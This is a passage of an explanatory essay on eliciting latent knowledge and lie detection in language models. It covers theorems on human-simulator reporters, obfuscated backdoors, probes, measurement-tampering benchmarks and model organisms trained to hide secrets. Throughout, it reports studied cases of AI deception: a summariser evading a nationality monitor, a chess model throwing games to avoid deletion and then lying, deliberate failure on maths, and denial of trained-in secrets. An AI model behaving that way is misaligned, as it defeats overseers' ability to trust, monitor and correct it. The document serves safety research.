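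### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 5.2 depends heavily on the assumption that training is indifferent between systems that do equally well. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Given that assumption, they only have to show that a dishonest system with a perfect score exists. In the abstract, they describe the result as covering any feedback-based method that depends only on behaviour, but the theorem also requires indifference.

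Real training probably isn't indifferent, because gradient descent reaches some solutions much more easily than others. Christiano and colleagues tried penalties to make it favour the direct translator, but nobody yet knows whether it does. The definition refers to what developers know, though, so if they learn more about how networks generalise, the theorem could stop applying to a training method even if the method stays the same.

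Developers could also examine a reporter's internals as well as its behaviour. Two reporters that give identical answers in training may compute them differently, and a method that reads internals might tell them apart. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest using such methods to provide feedback.

The theorem also establishes only that training *may* return a simulator. It gives no probability, so it would still hold if 999 in 1,000 training runs produced an honest reporter.

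Better evaluators would reduce the damage too. Suppose the engineer in the invented example could use software to find 30 of the 40 hidden bugs. A reporter that simulated that engineer would make 10 mistakes on the new snippets instead of 40. The theorem would still apply because of the remaining 10, but the system would be considerably safer to use.

Friedl and colleagues make the problem easier in one respect by setting ontology mismatch aside. They assume that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. This makes the negative result more worrying, since feedback can't guarantee honesty even when everyone shares the same concepts. Theorem 4.1 is less reassuring, though, because a system with alien concepts might have no variable for the question to refer to, and Friedl and colleagues note that it is then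 unclear what an honest answer would be.

### Making almost any answer true

An argument from mathematical logic begins with the case where that assumption fails. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which works like a dictionary by assigning each word to something. A reporter needs such a dictionary to turn the predictor's internal states into English. Even if developers could guarantee that the reporter never misreports what its dictionary gives, training would still produce a dictionary that makes the human's answers true. The word "diamond" might be assigned to whatever the predictor uses to represent eggs.

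A made-up example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a network has 20 internal on–off signals that vary at random, and people have labelled ten scenes. Consider rules of the form "the diamond is there if an odd number of these signals are on". There are about a million such rules, and each wrong one has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so about a thousand wrong rules would fit. With forty labelled scenes, the expected number falls to about one-millionth. Each extra label halves the expected number of wrong rules that fit, but each extra signal doubles it, and real networks have a great many signals.

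More data and a preference for simple dictionaries therefore help against coincidences, but not against a reporter that works out what the human would say and then constructs a dictionary that makes those answers true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is true under some interpretation, and logicians have procedures for building one. A reporter that does this fits every label a human could give, and in practice it is a human simulator, even though each of its answers is "true" under a dictionary.

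This argument describes what could happen, and it treats the network as if it thought in neat true-or-false sentences. Developers might also penalise a reporter for building a new dictionary for each question. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in actual networks. The paper studies causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Researchers copy part of the network's internal state from one input to another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They first need a map showing which part of the state corresponds to which step of the algorithm.

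Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, it can match any network to any algorithm for the task the network performs. They then tested such maps on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The task was to complete sentences such as one where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. With a complicated enough map, the untrained models matched an algorithm for this task 100% of the time on test examples. Linear maps, which only take weighted sums, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

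The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. In another experiment, on a small network, even the complicated maps stayed at about 50% for one algorithm. Still, a perfect match was possible with an untrained model, so a perfect match alone is very little evidence of what a model is doing.

Restricting researchers to linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used nearly the simplest maps available to find, in Llama 3.1 8B, a step of an algorithm that the model apparently doesn't use. The model adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and they looked for the step of carrying a one. Replacing the supposed carry in 27 + 64 with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and their map often produced changes of this kind. But when they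 deleted the part of the internal state that the map had picked out, accuracy fell only to 98.8%.

The map had combined two unrelated directions in the model's internal space. One distinguished sums that need a carry from sums that don't, and the other could push the answer up or down by ten. The researchers could detect this by plotting how the output changed across that part of the space, because a genuine grammatical feature produced a different pattern. So an extra check can expose at least some false translations.

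The person who made the argument from logic proposed training reporters on the judgements of experts who study network internals, so that training would have to take the network's structure into account. They also proposed following each concept from the moment it appears in training. "Neptune" refers to Neptune partly because astronomers gave the planet that name in 1846, and a network's concepts might likewise be easier to identify for someone who saw them form.

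### Scrambled weights

Cryptography offers another reason to watch training. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs, is possible. If two programs of equal length always give the same outputs, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. If two such programs were predictors that made identical forecasts by different reasoning, an analyst with the complete scrambled code couldn't work out which reasoning it used.

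The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concludes that if someone could adversarially scramble a model's weights in this way, standard analysis of the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. It has proved a related result about backdoors, hidden changes that make a model misbehave on a secret trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can reliably recognise the trigger for a general class of programs, even with full access to the code. An efficient defence exists for classes of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that these theorems apply to models that hide their aims only as far as the analogy holds.

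The obfuscation argument requires a person or a capable system to scramble the network deliberately, and it gives no reason to think that ordinary gradient descent does this by accident. It shows that no method for reading finished networks can work on every possible network, but not how well a method would work on the networks that companies train.

The Alignment Research Center's answer is to watch the network during training and record each new structure as it enters the weights. Recovering two large primes from their product may be infeasible, but someone who watched the multiplication already knows them. Similarly, the overseer would add each fact the model learns to a description of the model, and so would know about any scientific discovery the model might use in a harmful plan. The organisation thinks all such facts could probably be extracted during training, while arguments from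 cryptography suggest that extracting them from the finished model would be completely infeasible.

So far the plan is a hope. The staff member who describes it admits that the organisation doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and writes that continued failure on simple examples would be a huge red flag. The plan also requires access to the whole training run, so an outside auditor with only the finished model couldn't use it.

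### What a proof tells a funder

Impossibility theorems often leave plenty of useful work to do. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Programmers still prove that particular programs stop, and write programs in ways that make such proofs easier.

The 2026 theorems do lower the value of some spending. If training is indifferent between the honest reporter and the simulator, buying more labels for cases that people already judge correctly won't separate them. With a million such snippets instead of 1,000, both would still score 100%. The money might achieve more if spent on finding out which reporters gradient descent tends to produce, or on helping evaluators with the cases they now get wrong. The argument from logic is a reason to fund checks on whether a model uses the concept that a method is supposed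 to have found. And if the obfuscation argument matters in practice, researchers need records from training runs, which are much easier to keep at the time than to reconstruct later.

None of these results measures tractability, because a theorem about what training might produce doesn't give the probability that it will. They are a reason to give up hope of guaranteed honesty from human feedback alone, unless there is reason to think that training favours honest systems, but they do little to weaken the case for a method that usually works.

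## Can anyone know what a model believes?

To find out whether a method usually works, researchers have to test it on cases where they already know the right answer. For a lie detector, the right answer depends on what the model believed, which can differ both from what it said and from what is true. Suppose a bridge opened in 1932 and someone asks a model for the year:

| The model believes | The model answers | Is the answer true? | Is it a lie? |
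|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 1932 | Yes | No |
| 1931 | 1931 | No | No |
| 1932 | 1931 | No | Yes |
| 1931 | 1932 | Yes | Yes |

Anyone can look up when the bridge opened, but it is much harder to find out what the model believes. Without knowing that, nobody can tell the mistake in the second row from the lie in the third. In the cases ELK is ultimately meant for, such as a perfectly concealed theft from the vault, people know neither the facts nor what the model believes.

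*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that many tests of honesty actually measure accuracy. It measured the two separately and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

Researchers usually infer what a model believes by asking it a question in a neutral setting. They then ask the same question in a situation that encourages a false answer, and call the new answer a lie if it contradicts the neutral one. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) still relies on such labels, counting a reply as a lie if researchers told the model to deceive and it then got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. This method assumes that the model holds the same belief in both settings, which Smith and colleagues say is sometimes false. They also doubt that many of these "lies" are the kind of deception that matters most for safety.

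### Stick insects and poker players

Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, which aims to create a false belief in pursuit of a goal. They do so because developers can often fix other kinds of deception without a detector. For example, a company can measure how often its chatbot flatters people and train it to do so less, but a strategic deceiver might behave well whenever it suspects that someone is measuring it.

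They borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. An opossum instinctively plays dead when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and would play differently against an opponent who thought differently. Only the poker player deceives strategically. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum.

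It can be hard to tell a reflex from a strategy from one observation. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries in more critical language, and the monitor did not detect this. The model might have been concealing its reasons, or it might have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues guess it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they say it would take further experiments to find out. Until someone runs them, nobody knows whether a good deception detector should flag this behaviour.

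### Playing a part

Companies train their chatbots to be honest, so researchers often use fiction to get lies out of them. In one scenario from Ren and colleagues' benchmark, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. After an incident, the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that it was, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The benchmark counts this answer as dishonest. Smith and colleagues compare it to an actor saying false things to an audience that knows they are fiction.

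Researchers asked several Google models whether they would expect to meet instructions like those in the benchmark in real use. All except Gemma, a smaller model, found most groups of the benchmark's scenarios much less plausible than real developers' instructions. When asked what job the author of the instructions probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer, but it seldom made those guesses about the real instructions. The questions themselves may have made the models suspicious, so the experiment doesn't show what a model assumes when nobody asks.

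Another of their examples involves no obvious fiction. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the correct answer will help them build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which appears to be a lie to prevent harm, but then explained that it was deliberately obstructing the user. A model that wanted to fool the user would be unlikely to admit this, so Smith and colleagues think it was trying to refuse while following the format. They used an early version of the dataset, which its creators have since changed, and they accept that a more capable model might lie without confessing.

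Role-play also makes it unclear what a detector should measure. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who believe false things, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to separate true answers from false ones, particularly when both came from the same character. This is a failure if the probes are meant to track what the model knows. But if a model adopts a character's beliefs while playing the part, a probe that follows the character may be measuring the model's beliefs correctly.

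One reader of Smith and colleagues questions whether models have a real self distinct from the roles they play. Human actors have their own personality and drop the part if the stakes get too high. A model that has only learned to predict text can imitate almost anyone on the internet, and further training may only make the helpful assistant its most likely character. The reader thinks safety depends on whether a model would stop acting in a real emergency, which is hard to test without creating one.

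### When a prompt changes the belief

To try to make Gemini lie about its identity, Smith and colleagues told it in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. They then told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself. In Ren and colleagues' scenarios, this request almost always made Gemini drop the role and answer as itself, but here it usually went on claiming to be Qwen. It gave up the claim only after long interrogation with convincing evidence, or in response to contrived prompts like those people use to get round a model's safety training.

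When the instructions said "Pretend you are Qwen", asking Gemini to stop role-playing worked. Smith and colleagues therefore think that the plain version changed what Gemini believed about itself, and that Gemini wasn't just obeying its instructions. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a benchmark that labelled it a lie would mark down any detector that correctly classified it as honest.

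Asking a model the same thing in several ways works well for finding out what it believes when it has no reason to lie. But once it may be lying, its answers are no longer reliable evidence, and researchers have to assume that it still believes what it said earlier under neutral questioning.

People can infer what an animal believes by combining what it does with what it wants. A dog that wants food and creeps towards an unattended plate presumably believes that there is food on it. Researchers are much less sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and in conversation its only actions are words. If a person says a safe is empty and then takes money out of it, the action reveals what they believed, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, observers have only two statements and no obvious way to tell which one it believes.

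### Ways round the missing labels

Smith and colleagues examine five ways round these problems and find each of them useful but incomplete.

Researchers could look for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its reason for making them. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception, and a strategic deceiver would often need to make them. But researchers would still have to establish what the model believes, decide how to treat fiction, and check that the prompt hadn't changed the belief. They would also miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models could reliably deceive people with statements that were misleading but not false.

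A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, sometimes shows clearly that an answer is deceptive, as when the model writes that it intends to deceive the user. But this method labels an answer as honest whenever the model deceives without writing about it. A detector trained on such labels might learn only to recognise written talk of deceiving, and would then fail on a model that kept its plans out of its reasoning.

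Researchers can try to settle what a model believes by training a chosen belief into it, but they still have to check that the training worked. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or learned to produce it as a reflex. The better a model conceals its belief, the harder it is to tell which of these happened.

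Researchers could instead study agents that cheat on realistic tasks, for example by altering the tests meant to check their code. An agent's actions can contradict its statements, which makes its beliefs easier to infer. But realistic settings also allow more innocent explanations, so each case takes more work to label. Smith and colleagues are still optimistic about this approach and suggest that developers could specify which harmful behaviours they want to catch without deciding whether each is strategic.

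A detector trained on simple lies might happen to work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but nobody could demonstrate it without examples of strategic deception. A company would want such a demonstration before delaying a product because the detector raised an alarm.

They also propose a test that doesn't require labeling individual statements. Two equally good players compete at a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets a lie detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the games. The detector might still learn something specific to the game, such as which player has the role that usually lies, so researchers would have to vary the rules. The test was also hard to run in 2025 because models struggled to lie well without writing out their reasoning, and a player who could read that reasoning would hardly need a detector.

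### Looking for beliefs inside the network

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), philosophers B. A. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested whether probes could read a model's beliefs directly. They used LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta, and sets of true and false statements on seven topics. They trained probes on six topics and tested them on the seventh. The probes were right 81–83% of the time on scientific facts and about 97% of the time on capital cities.

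Researchers then tested the probes on sentences negated with "not". A probe that detects the model's beliefs should classify "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as false if it classifies "The earth orbits the sun" as true. On negated scientific facts, accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 53–60%. The probes had apparently learned something that accompanied truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

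Levinstein and Herrmann accept that adding more negated sentences to a probe's training set would probably help. They see the labels as a harder problem, because people can label only statements they are sure about. Among those statements, "true" coincides almost perfectly with "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to check online", so a probe could learn any of these properties and score equally well. They also got poor results with contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for beliefs without using labels.

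Even a perfectly accurate probe might not detect beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a nephew whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The nephew makes excellent forecasts by reversing everything the uncle says. These forecasts come entirely from the uncle, but they aren't what he believes, as the uncle's own share purchases show. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate information that a network never uses to produce its output.

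Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turned these lessons into four requirements for calling something inside a model a belief:

- Accuracy: it should usually match the truth on matters the model is in a position to know.
- Coherence: it should respect logic, for instance by treating a statement and its negation as opposites.
- Uniformity: it should work in the same way across different subjects.
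- Use: the model should rely on it when producing its answers.

A representation can meet each requirement to varying degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't carry over. An economist can learn which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting them choose which event would win them a dollar. A model can't receive the dollar and might not care about it. But researchers can change a model's internal state and see whether its answer changes, which they can seldom do with people.

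Some sceptics argue that a language model can't have beliefs because all it does is predict the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it achieves it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans came to track the truth about many things in the process. Whether language models do too is a question for experiments.

Smith and colleagues use a looser definition, under which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict its behavior. A system could meet this definition without containing anything a probe could find. Their example is a chess program that searches through possible moves. It may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside so that another can attack, and an opponent can plan for them. But these attacks may result from the search without any part of the program representing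 the concept of a discovered attack.

Deception might be like that too. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, argue that finding deception inside a network first requires working out how a word like "deceive", which describes beliefs and intentions, relates to the network's mechanisms. In the comments, one of them agreed that some such states may have simple counterparts inside models, but objected to assuming that all do. This is a good reason to distrust a plan that depends on finding "the deception circuit". It is a weaker objection to measuring what a model believes about particular facts, since much of the evidence about such beliefs comes from behaviour.

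### A reply from a researcher in the field

Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who worked on one of the lie-detection benchmarks that the DeepMind team criticised, largely accepted the criticism. Replying to Smith and colleagues, Marks called progress on honesty and lie detection "fraught and slow going" for the reasons they give, and told newcomers to expect difficult work. But Marks still considered the work tractable, mainly because researchers can look for statements that a model believes to be false without considering its intentions. Marks thinks that for many factual statements, though not all, there is a clear fact about whether the model believes them, and that experiments can establish it.

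Marks and colleagues defend the same position in appendix F of Anthropic's 2025 post on honesty and lie detection, where they also respond to the worry that a model might not have known it was lying when it made a statement. They describe the detector's task as determining whether an AI believes a factual statement it has made. A falsehood produced by reflex would then count as a lie if the model believes otherwise. This definition doesn't help identify schemers, but it is useful to anyone deciding whether to rely on the statement.

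As an example of how to measure belief, Marks points to Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted false facts in language models and tested how deeply the models believed them. One of the facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They looked for three signs of belief:

- Generality: the model should use the fact when nobody mentions it, for example when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
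- Robustness: it should stand by the fact when told that it has been trained on something false, or when another model argues against it for four turns.
- Internal representation: its activations for the fact should resemble those for things it really knows.

Researchers implanted 24 claims, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The most successful method was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Models trained this way generally used the claims in new tasks and defended them in argument. Stating a claim in a persuasive prompt also affected the model's work, but the model often abandoned the claim under pressure. Researchers can therefore use such pressure to check whether a prompt has changed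 a model's belief or only its behaviour.

The signs don't always agree, though. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the prompted facts as true, including many that the model abandoned when challenged. Slocum and colleagues trained a stricter probe on a smaller model to look for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. It detected most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones that the model had learned from documents. They warn that a detectable difference doesn't prove disbelief, because the probe may be detecting some quirk of the invented documents.

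Models trained to believe the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could recognise it as false when asked to find errors in a text. In a case like this, there may be no single answer to what the model believes. Researchers could limit a benchmark to facts on which all the tests agree, which would make the labels more reliable but leave the difficult cases untested.

### Which beliefs can be measured

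Marks's reply works best for ordinary facts, such as the year a bridge opened. The model has encountered such facts often enough to hold a stable view of them, the facts have consequences that researchers can test, and the model has no reason to hide its view in every setting.

Comparing a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure works less well when the model is unsure. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) used this comparison to collect about 200,000 examples for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. When they had GPT-5 review the labels with full information about each case, about a quarter changed. Many of the disputed labels came from tests of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A hint from the user sometimes changed the answer at random, and the researchers had originally labelled the change a lie if the new answer happened to agree with the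 user. In tests of whether models judge a text differently when told that they wrote it, 46% of the labels were unstable. Even after the review, Hopkins and colleagues found it "difficult to trust even our best labels". Repeating the neutral question would help identify cases where the model never had a firm belief to contradict.

A model's statements about its own reasons are harder still to judge. Hopkins and colleagues gave models examples in which a star marked the correct answer, then put the star beside a wrong one. Models that chose the starred answer often justified it with arguments about the subject matter and never mentioned the star. The part of the network that writes the explanation may have no access to the real cause of the choice. If so, the model is inventing a plausible reason rather than lying, because it has no contrary belief to conceal.

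These tests mostly can't measure goals and intentions. Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts, and they note that safety work may involve whole systems of belief or beliefs about values.

A model's beliefs are also harder to establish when it knows more than its testers. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective* describes a contest for lie detectors in which an AI judge could use its own knowledge as a stand-in for the suspect's. This fails when the suspect knows more than the judge, which is the situation ELK is about.

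Behavioural tests would also fail to expose a human simulator in the vault. It would consistently treat the stolen diamond as safe in other tasks and argue that it was safe, so it would appear sincere. To discover otherwise, researchers would have to show that the predictor behind it was using information about the theft.

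## Can models built with known secrets stand in for ground truth?

Researchers who can't find out what a model believes can try to give it a secret they already know. They train or pressure the model to keep this knowledge out of its answers, then test whether a method recovers it. Because they chose the secret, they can check whether the method's answer is right. But the result means little if the model never really had the knowledge, or if planted secrets are easier or harder to find than those a model keeps on its own.

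### A diamond in a Python list

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault story into a test for real language models. The vault is a list in a short Python program, and it starts with an object called Diamond. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code. Three measurements then check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault's contents. Measurement tampering means interfering with such checks so that they all look good when the outcome is bad. For example, after other code has rigged the shine reading and the printout, the robber might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock.

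The researchers trained the model to predict the measurements rather than training a secret into it. They assumed that it would have to work out where the diamond was to predict them well. Labelling was easy, because anyone can check whether the diamond is still in the list after the code has run. The researchers gave the methods under test 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. In a tenth of the untrusted programs, all the measurements were positive although the diamond was gone, but the methods had no labels showing which ones.

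The most successful method used failed attempts at tampering. If one check finds a diamond and another doesn't, there has probably been tampering, so the researchers trained a probe to recognise those cases and then used it on programs where all the checks agreed. The probe separated real diamonds from fakes with an AUROC of 0.93.

Some details make this score less impressive. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, the results hardly changed, which suggests the model relied more on patterns in the data than on an understanding of code. Another method reached 0.89, but a version that left out part of the procedure reached 0.90, so its inventors' theory of how it worked was probably wrong.

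The methods did worse on the other three datasets. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI under orders to make a profit, predicted what an auditor would find, and decided whether the money was there, so the "truth" was another model's opinion. In the dataset closest to everyday engineering, the task was to spot functions that pass their tests but are wrong, and no method beat the simplest baselines. The model also predicted the test results poorly, so it may have had little knowledge to extract.

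### Alice and Bob

A model can also learn to give wrong answers on cue. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he would say that 123 + 45 = 268 is true, while Alice would say that 123 + 45 = 168 is true. The team trained a "quirky" model for each combination of eight base models and twelve tasks, 96 in total.

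The hardest test imitated the position of a human overseer. The researchers trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions, where people could check the answers, and tested them on Bob's hardest. A probe that followed Bob's answers would have scored 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, so the share of the gap it recovered was

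(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76,

or 75% before rounding. When the questions didn't get harder between training and testing, the best method recovered 89%. The correct answer was therefore often readable inside the model while it was giving Bob's wrong one.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that learned what Alice's easy questions look like inside the network and flagged anything unusual. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Although the name in the prompt always differed, the detector was probably responding to more than that, because it did worse on tasks where the model had barely learned Bob's mistakes.

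These results depended on how the researchers had built the models. They had mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. When they retrained all the weights instead, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. Varying the wording of the questions lowered recovery more. On one model, the average across all methods fell from 63% to 41%, and contrast-consistent search, which looks for beliefs without labels, recovered nothing.

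### Models trained to keep a secret

Nobody trained the quirky models to deny anything, so Bob's mistakes are not secrets in the usual sense. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* introduces three families of models that use a piece of knowledge but deny having it.

The Taboo models learned a secret word from 300 conversations that hinted at the word without containing it. Another family of models learned the user's gender from 500 answers that suited only a man or only a woman. The remaining model received a hidden instruction in each prompt, written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. It had to obey the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, without revealing it. Further training examples taught all the models to resist questions about the secret.

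To check that each model had learned its secret, the researchers gave it a task that required the knowledge. For example, they asked a Taboo model to give hints about any word, and the hints were usually about its secret word. They then gave each elicitation method's output to a smaller model, which had to guess the secret.

When an auditor asked for the secret directly, the most successful trick was to write the start of a reply and let the model finish it. Another trick, almost as simple, was to have the model write the *user's* next message, beginning with words like "Yes, it's:". Both succeeded more than 90% of the time on gender and on the hidden instructions. Methods that read the model's internals also helped, but less. Almost nothing worked on the Taboo models, apparently because training had suppressed one English word so strongly. Combining one of these tricks with asking for the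 word in another language raised the success rate.

An earlier draft of the paper reported much better results for white-box methods on the Taboo models, but the training data alone made those results misleading. The researchers had trained the models only on conversations related to the secret, which biased the activations towards it and made it unrealistically easy to read. In the later version, they mixed in ten unrelated conversations for every relevant one.

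### Liars' Bench

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) uses the belief-relative definition of a lie and includes both lies elicited by prompts and lies that researchers trained into models. Some of its models keep the user's gender secret or deny being able to read an encoded instruction. Others do worse on a reading test when the prompt contains a certain type of phrase. In another setting, a model counts as lying if it answers a question correctly when the question is worded in several harmless ways but incorrectly when the user mentions a harmful purpose.

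Detectors that had seemed to work on simpler lies did badly on this benchmark. Cooney and colleagues describe the results as close to chance in many settings, both for probes and for the method that asks the model unrelated questions. Hopkins and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that detectors don't generalise from one type of lie to another.

Some of the answers labelled as lies may have been correct, though, because the answer key for the harmful-purpose questions seems to contain errors. These questions come from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Cooney and colleagues had a model without the usual refusals check the key, and it objected to about 30% of the questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, it disagreed with the key in 34% of the cases that the benchmark labelled as lies, against 13% of those labelled honest. The checker makes mistakes too, but spot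 checks by hand found a similar rate of errors.

The definition is also unclear about when a model must hold the belief. *Liars' Bench* accepts a contrary belief that the model shows in any context, while Cooney and colleagues require the model to hold it when it lies.

### Thirteen models with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and concluded that none offered strong enough evidence of belief to support confident claims about lie detection. Many were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself proved unreliable. When the researchers asked the ordinary model about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, it falsely claimed to have them on 17.5–20% of the questions. Two newer Qwen models did so at most 2.5% of the time.

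They therefore built new model organisms from those Qwen models, which reason in writing before they answer. Each has a hidden behaviour, such as assuming that every user is a woman, inventing academic citations about AI safety, or deliberately failing maths questions asked in English. Four of the seven behaviours came from *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models trained not to confess, because a model that confesses freely is trivial to detect. Combining seven behaviours with two base models would give fourteen model organisms, but they used thirteen because one didn't lie consistently enough.

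The researchers deliberately trained all of these lies into the models. They wrote a prompt describing the behaviour, collected the base model's answers while it followed that prompt, and had another model tidy them up. They then trained the base model on the answers with the prompt removed. The trained model reasons openly about its secret but denies it in the reply. When asked whether the user is male or female, for example, it reasons that she is female and should not be told so, then replies that it has no information.

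To verify the beliefs, the researchers filtered the finished models' answers and discarded any whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. Since the models might only have learned to recite the reasoning, they also tested some of the beliefs on unfamiliar tasks. One task was to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models based on the older Qwen model used their supposed belief in 60% of such cases, and those based on the newer one did so in 78%. The maths models reasoned about failing on purpose in 94% of new problems. A male-user model from *Liars' Bench* used its belief in 49% of cases.

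For comparison, the team created Varied Deception without training the model to lie. It consists of about 5,000 answers to trivia questions, given under 64 prompts that encourage honesty and 64 that encourage lying through instructions, pressure or role-play. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Their prompts induced the lies, so these weren't spontaneous either, and some of the role-playing prompts may have changed what the model believed.

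The team measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so that 0.5 is chance. These are the medians for the same Qwen models:

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Another detector, a GPT-5.5 Pro judge that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had kept only answers whose reasoning revealed the secret. The probe on the answer scored 0.52 because the cut-off set on ordinary conversations no longer worked. It still tended to rank lies above honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75.

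The prompted lies and the trained lies concerned different things, so the detectors may have failed for a reason other than training. To test this, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in a prompt, without fine-tuning it. Two of the detectors still performed at chance, so they couldn't detect this kind of lie whether it was prompted or trained. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted secret, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline on the trained one.

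### Lies brought out by pressure

Hopkins and colleagues, working with Anthropic, put models from eight families into twelve situations that tempt them to say something false, rather than training them to lie. In one, a chess program learns that it will be shut down and deleted if its rating gets too high, so it picks a losing move and insists that the move was the best one. These lies weren't entirely spontaneous, because the researchers designed the situations to encourage them. In some of the debate scenarios, the prompt explicitly told the model to lie.

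The team then trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 to answer the question "Did you lie?" about such transcripts. On types of lie included in the training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking an untrained model. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and training on more types of lie didn't improve detection of new types.

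The exceptions suggest that the detectors had learned the surface features of a situation. Training on cases where a model denied being able to draw pictures out of text characters helped detect deliberate failure at chess, and both involve a false claim of inability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. However, noisy labels would also make transfer look worse than it is.

A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98–0.99 without special training when asked to judge transcripts. Models of every size judged better when asked whether *another* AI had lied. These results are encouraging for monitoring, but a model that reads the whole transcript may find the lie in the text, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone can extract a belief that isn't evident from the text.

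### Secrets that companies trained in

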